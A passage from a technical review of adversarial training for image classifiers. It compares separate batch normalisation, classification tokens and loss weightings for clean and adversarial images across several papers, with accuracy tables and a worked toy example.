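The mean μ and standard deviation σ are the layer's statistics. They come from the current batch in training and from a running average over earlier batches in testing. The scale γ and offset β are learned weights. Xie and Yuille's two-domain hypothesis is that clean and adversarial images come from different domains, so statistics computed over a mixture suit neither.

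To test it, they gave the network separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shared all the other weights between them. They also tried group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately and so never mixes the two kinds.

| Training images | Normalisation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | One set | 39.2% |
| Both | One set | 20.9% |
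| Both | Separate sets, adversarial set used in testing | 38.3% |
| Both | Group normalisation | 39.0% |

With the clean set, the same network had a standard accuracy of 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary network. But a user who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked has to choose one set for all images. With the adversarial set, standard accuracy was only 64.4%, compared with 62.3% for training on adversarial images alone. With group normalisation, it was 67.5%.

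Xie and Yuille also tested whether the shared weights are useful for both kinds of image. They took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch normalisation layers on clean ones, which raised standard accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. However, a network trained on clean images still had a robust accuracy of 0% after they retrained those layers on adversarial images. The feature account would predict this difference, because a network trained only on clean images relies on fragile features.

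### Adversarial images as extra training data

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used separate normalisation in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* to raise standard accuracy instead of robustness. In their method, AdvProp, the trainer generates adversarial images from each batch by attacking the network through an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers. The clean images pass through the main layers and the adversarial images through the auxiliary ones, and the trainer updates the network to lower the sum of the two losses. After training, the user discards the auxiliary layers.

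On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. A larger version reached 85.5%, a record at the time for training without extra data. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose more on unusual images, by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, and by 4.8 points on images with altered textures but intact shapes.

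AdvProp trained networks on adversarial images with their inherited labels, and the networks became better at recognising ordinary photographs. At the budgets used, 1/255 to 4/255, the inherited labels must therefore have helped more than they hurt. The benefit can disappear at larger budgets. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained vision transformers in a similar way on several smaller datasets. On SVHN, standard accuracy was 97.88% with ordinary training, 98.38% with a budget of 1/255 and 96.18% with 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 94.63%, 96.68% and 96.34%. Both accounts allow for a decline at larger budgets, because the attack either reverses more of the useful features or makes more of the labels wrong.

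### Separate statistics or separate weights?

Xie and Yuille's second set of batch normalisation layers added new scales and offsets as well as new statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues tested these changes separately by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. When clean and adversarial images shared everything, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. When they shared only the statistics, robust accuracy was above 34%, matching the result with fully separate layers.

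Group normalisation also failed when the two kinds of image shared its scales and offsets, although it never mixes their statistics. This contradicts the 39.0% that Xie and Yuille measured. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their own attack, which was untargeted and therefore stronger.

A model needs very few separate weights for clean and adversarial images. A vision transformer receives a classification token, a list of 768 learned numbers, along with the pieces of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues gave a transformer with 86 million weights one such token for clean images and another for adversarial ones.

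| Training on ImageNet | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both, clean token used in testing | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both, adversarial token used in testing | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Swapping the clean token for the adversarial one changes only 768 numbers, but it turns an accurate, fragile classifier into a fairly robust one. A weighted average of the two tokens gives results in between, so a user can choose a compromise without retraining. But neither token gives both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy, and training on adversarial images alone still gives the most robust network. Lowering the clean share from 0.5 to 0.4 slightly raised both standard accuracy with the clean token, to 83.76%, and robust accuracy with the adversarial token, to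 52.19%.

### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, challenged the two-domain hypothesis using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they swapped the statistics during training, so that the network normalised adversarial images with clean statistics and clean images with adversarial ones. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 16/255 was 22.40% with the swap and 22.51% without it. If each kind of image needed its own statistics, the swap should have reduced accuracy much more.

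They then separated the statistics and the learned weights independently. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, using the adversarial version of whatever was separate.

| Statistics | Scales and offsets | Robust accuracy, budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Shared | Separate | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Separate | Shared | 42.96% | 10.64% |
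| Separate | Separate | 46.19% | 23.14% |

Weaker attacks do not reveal the failure of the fully shared network. Under ten-step PGD, its robust accuracy was 49.75% at the smaller budget and 29.86% at the larger one, close to the results with separate layers. This may be why Xie and Yuille, who tested with PGD, listed budgets of 8/255 and small datasets as exceptions where mixing does no harm.

The main visual evidence for two domains was a plot in which the clean and adversarial statistics differed widely. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two sets of statistics came from layers with different scales and offsets, which change the values that later layers receive. When they recomputed both sets with the same scales and offsets, the difference almost vanished. In an ordinary network, an attack with a budget of 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size,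 although the noise left accuracy at 86.6% and the attack reduced it to zero. By contrast, in *UNIFY*, Tareen and Yuan (2026) trained one network on five datasets that do differ, including handwritten digits and colour photographs, and found that a single shared set of layers hurt performance.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose a two-task hypothesis, that classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks are different tasks, so a network that shares every weight has to compromise between them. They predicted that separating other weights would also help, and tested this by giving a network with ordinary batch normalisation two output layers. With the adversarial output layer, robust accuracy at 16/255 was 16.50%, well above 0.48% but below the 22.51% for separate batch normalisation.

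Their most telling experiment still computed the statistics on clean and adversarial images together, but added a penalty to the mixed loss for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and adversarial versions of an image. Robust accuracy rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, while standard accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%. Mixing the statistics therefore can't be what prevents robustness.

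The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, which, in the notation of *SORA* (2026), minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\tfrac1\lambda\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

KL measures how far the second set of class probabilities is from the first, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. TRADES applies the dataset's label only to the clean image. The target for the attacked image is the network's own prediction for the clean one, so if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, the target for "dog" on the attacked image is 0.9 instead of 1. This target is softer than the dataset's label, but it still assumes that the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged.

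Part of the original explanation still holds. Separate statistics alone raised robust accuracy from 7.03% to 42.96% at a budget of 8/255, and the two-task hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why. At test time, the statistics also have to match the learned weights. When Zhang and colleagues combined the adversarial scales and offsets with the clean set's statistics, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.19% to 9.16%. Recomputing the statistics on clean images, with the adversarial scales and offsets in place, restored it to 46.55%. The two-task hypothesis is also loose, since almost any gain from separate weights would support it.

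### One faint feature in a mixed training set

An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows what mixing does to a single fragile feature. Suppose there are two classes, and a faint feature averages 0.5 in the direction of the label on clean images. A fixed attack flips it to −0.5. If a share α of the training images are clean, the feature's average agreement with the label is

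$$\alpha\cdot 0.5+(1-\alpha)\cdot(-0.5)=(2\alpha-1)\cdot 0.5 .$$

For simplicity, suppose every image has exactly the average value. Someone who knew only this feature and its meaning on clean images would say that every attacked image has the wrong label, and would put the share of wrong labels at 1 − α.

As in the earlier cat and dog example, an attack lowers a strong feature, such as the animal's shape, only from 1 to 0.9. The last column shows what would happen to the strong feature if the trainer "corrected" the attacked images' labels to match the faint feature.

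| Clean share α | Faint feature's agreement | Labels wrong by the faint feature | Strong feature's agreement | Strong feature's agreement after "correction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.975 | 0.525 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 100% | 0.9 | −0.9 |

For the faint feature, the two accounts describe the same fact. According to the feature account, the feature no longer predicts the label at α = 1/2, and according to the label-noise account, half the labels are wrong. Flipping the labels of a random half of the clean images would have the same effect on this feature, because each wrong label also turns 0.5 into −0.5.

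The two accounts differ in what happens to the strong feature. Random label flips would reduce its agreement to zero as well, whereas the attack leaves it at 0.95. On the feature account, the old label should therefore be kept, because it trains the classifier to rely on the animal's shape and ignore the faint feature. The old label is wrong only if the attack has changed what should decide the class. "Correcting" the labels would restore the faint feature's agreement to 0.5 and leave the strong one almost useless, much as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. Relabelling with a robust teacher largely avoids this problem, because such a teacher also mostly ignores the faint feature.

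So far the attack has been fixed. With a clean share of 1/4, the faint feature's agreement is −0.25, so a classifier could profit from reading it backwards, until the attacker adapted and reversed direction, as in the game that Balcan and colleagues studied. If the classifier gives the feature a weight w, an adaptive attacker can lower the score for the correct class by |w| on every attacked image, and the feature's average contribution to that score is

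$$0.5\,w-(1-\alpha)\,|w| .$$

For a positive weight, this equals (2α − 1) · 0.5 · w, as before. For a negative weight, it is always below zero. The classifier therefore gains from using the feature only when the clean share is above one half. In practice the threshold would be slightly higher, because cross-entropy gives more weight to images with low scores. The share of labels that look wrong is also no longer fixed by the training set, because an attacker gains nothing by flipping a feature that the classifier ignores.

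Separate scales avoid this compromise by letting the model keep the faint feature on clean images, where its agreement is 0.5, and set it to zero on adversarial images. This applies the two-task hypothesis to one feature.

The example doesn't explain why the fully shared transformer had no robustness at α = 1/2. A deep network may be able to do things a weighted sum can't, such as detect the perturbations used in training and rely on fragile features when those perturbations are absent. That would fit the large gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results of Zhang and colleagues, though their experiments don't test this explanation.

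### Mixed training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the simple mixture. Gorton and Lewis made their small networks robust with α = 0.5, so their finding that adversarial training reduces superposition comes from mixed training. The two-domain view also persists. *DisCoPatch* (2025) attributes the poor performance of batch normalisation in adversarial settings to the distinct distributions of clean and adversarial samples. *SOLAR* (2025) applies the idea of separate output layers to the related problem of training networks of several sizes inside one large network. It gives each size its own output layer and reports better accuracy and robustness.

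*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) argues that clean training can help adversarial training. It draws on a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that in clean training, each hidden unit learns one robust feature plus a small mixture of many others, and that this mixture makes the network vulnerable to adversarial examples. If the theory is right, a network can learn much of what it needs for robustness from clean images, and adversarial training only has to remove the mixture.

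Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, set the weight on clean images according to how the network responds to trial updates. For each batch, they compute one gradient from the clean images, one from the adversarial images, and one from the adversarial images after adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). They take a small trial step along each gradient and measure how much it raises the adversarial margin, which is the correct class's score on the attacked image minus the highest other score. They then choose gradient weights that add up to 1 and should raise the margin most. These weights may be negative, and a limit R on their overall size controls how far they can depart from an equal split.

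The clean gradient's weight was negative in most batches from the start of training, and soon in nearly all of them, which would correspond to a clean share below zero in the mixed loss. The network doesn't necessarily unlearn the clean images as a result, because the adversarial gradients partly point the same way as the clean one. For example, if the weights are −0.1, 0.55 and 0.55, and each adversarial gradient contains 0.9 of the clean one, the combined step still contains −0.1 + 0.99 = 0.89 of the clean gradient. Ye and colleagues found that the clean gradient's net contribution to the combined step was usually positive.

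On CIFAR-10, with a WRN-28-4 network, they compared the method with AWP alone.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

Stronger subtraction improved robustness to PGD but reduced it under AutoAttack, so part of the apparent gain depends on the attack used for testing. Mild subtraction worked better on CIFAR-100, where standard accuracy rose by 3.84 points and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.75. The faint-feature example would explain a gain in robustness, since a negative clean share pushes even harder against fragile features, but it would not predict that subtracting the clean gradient also improves accuracy on clean images.
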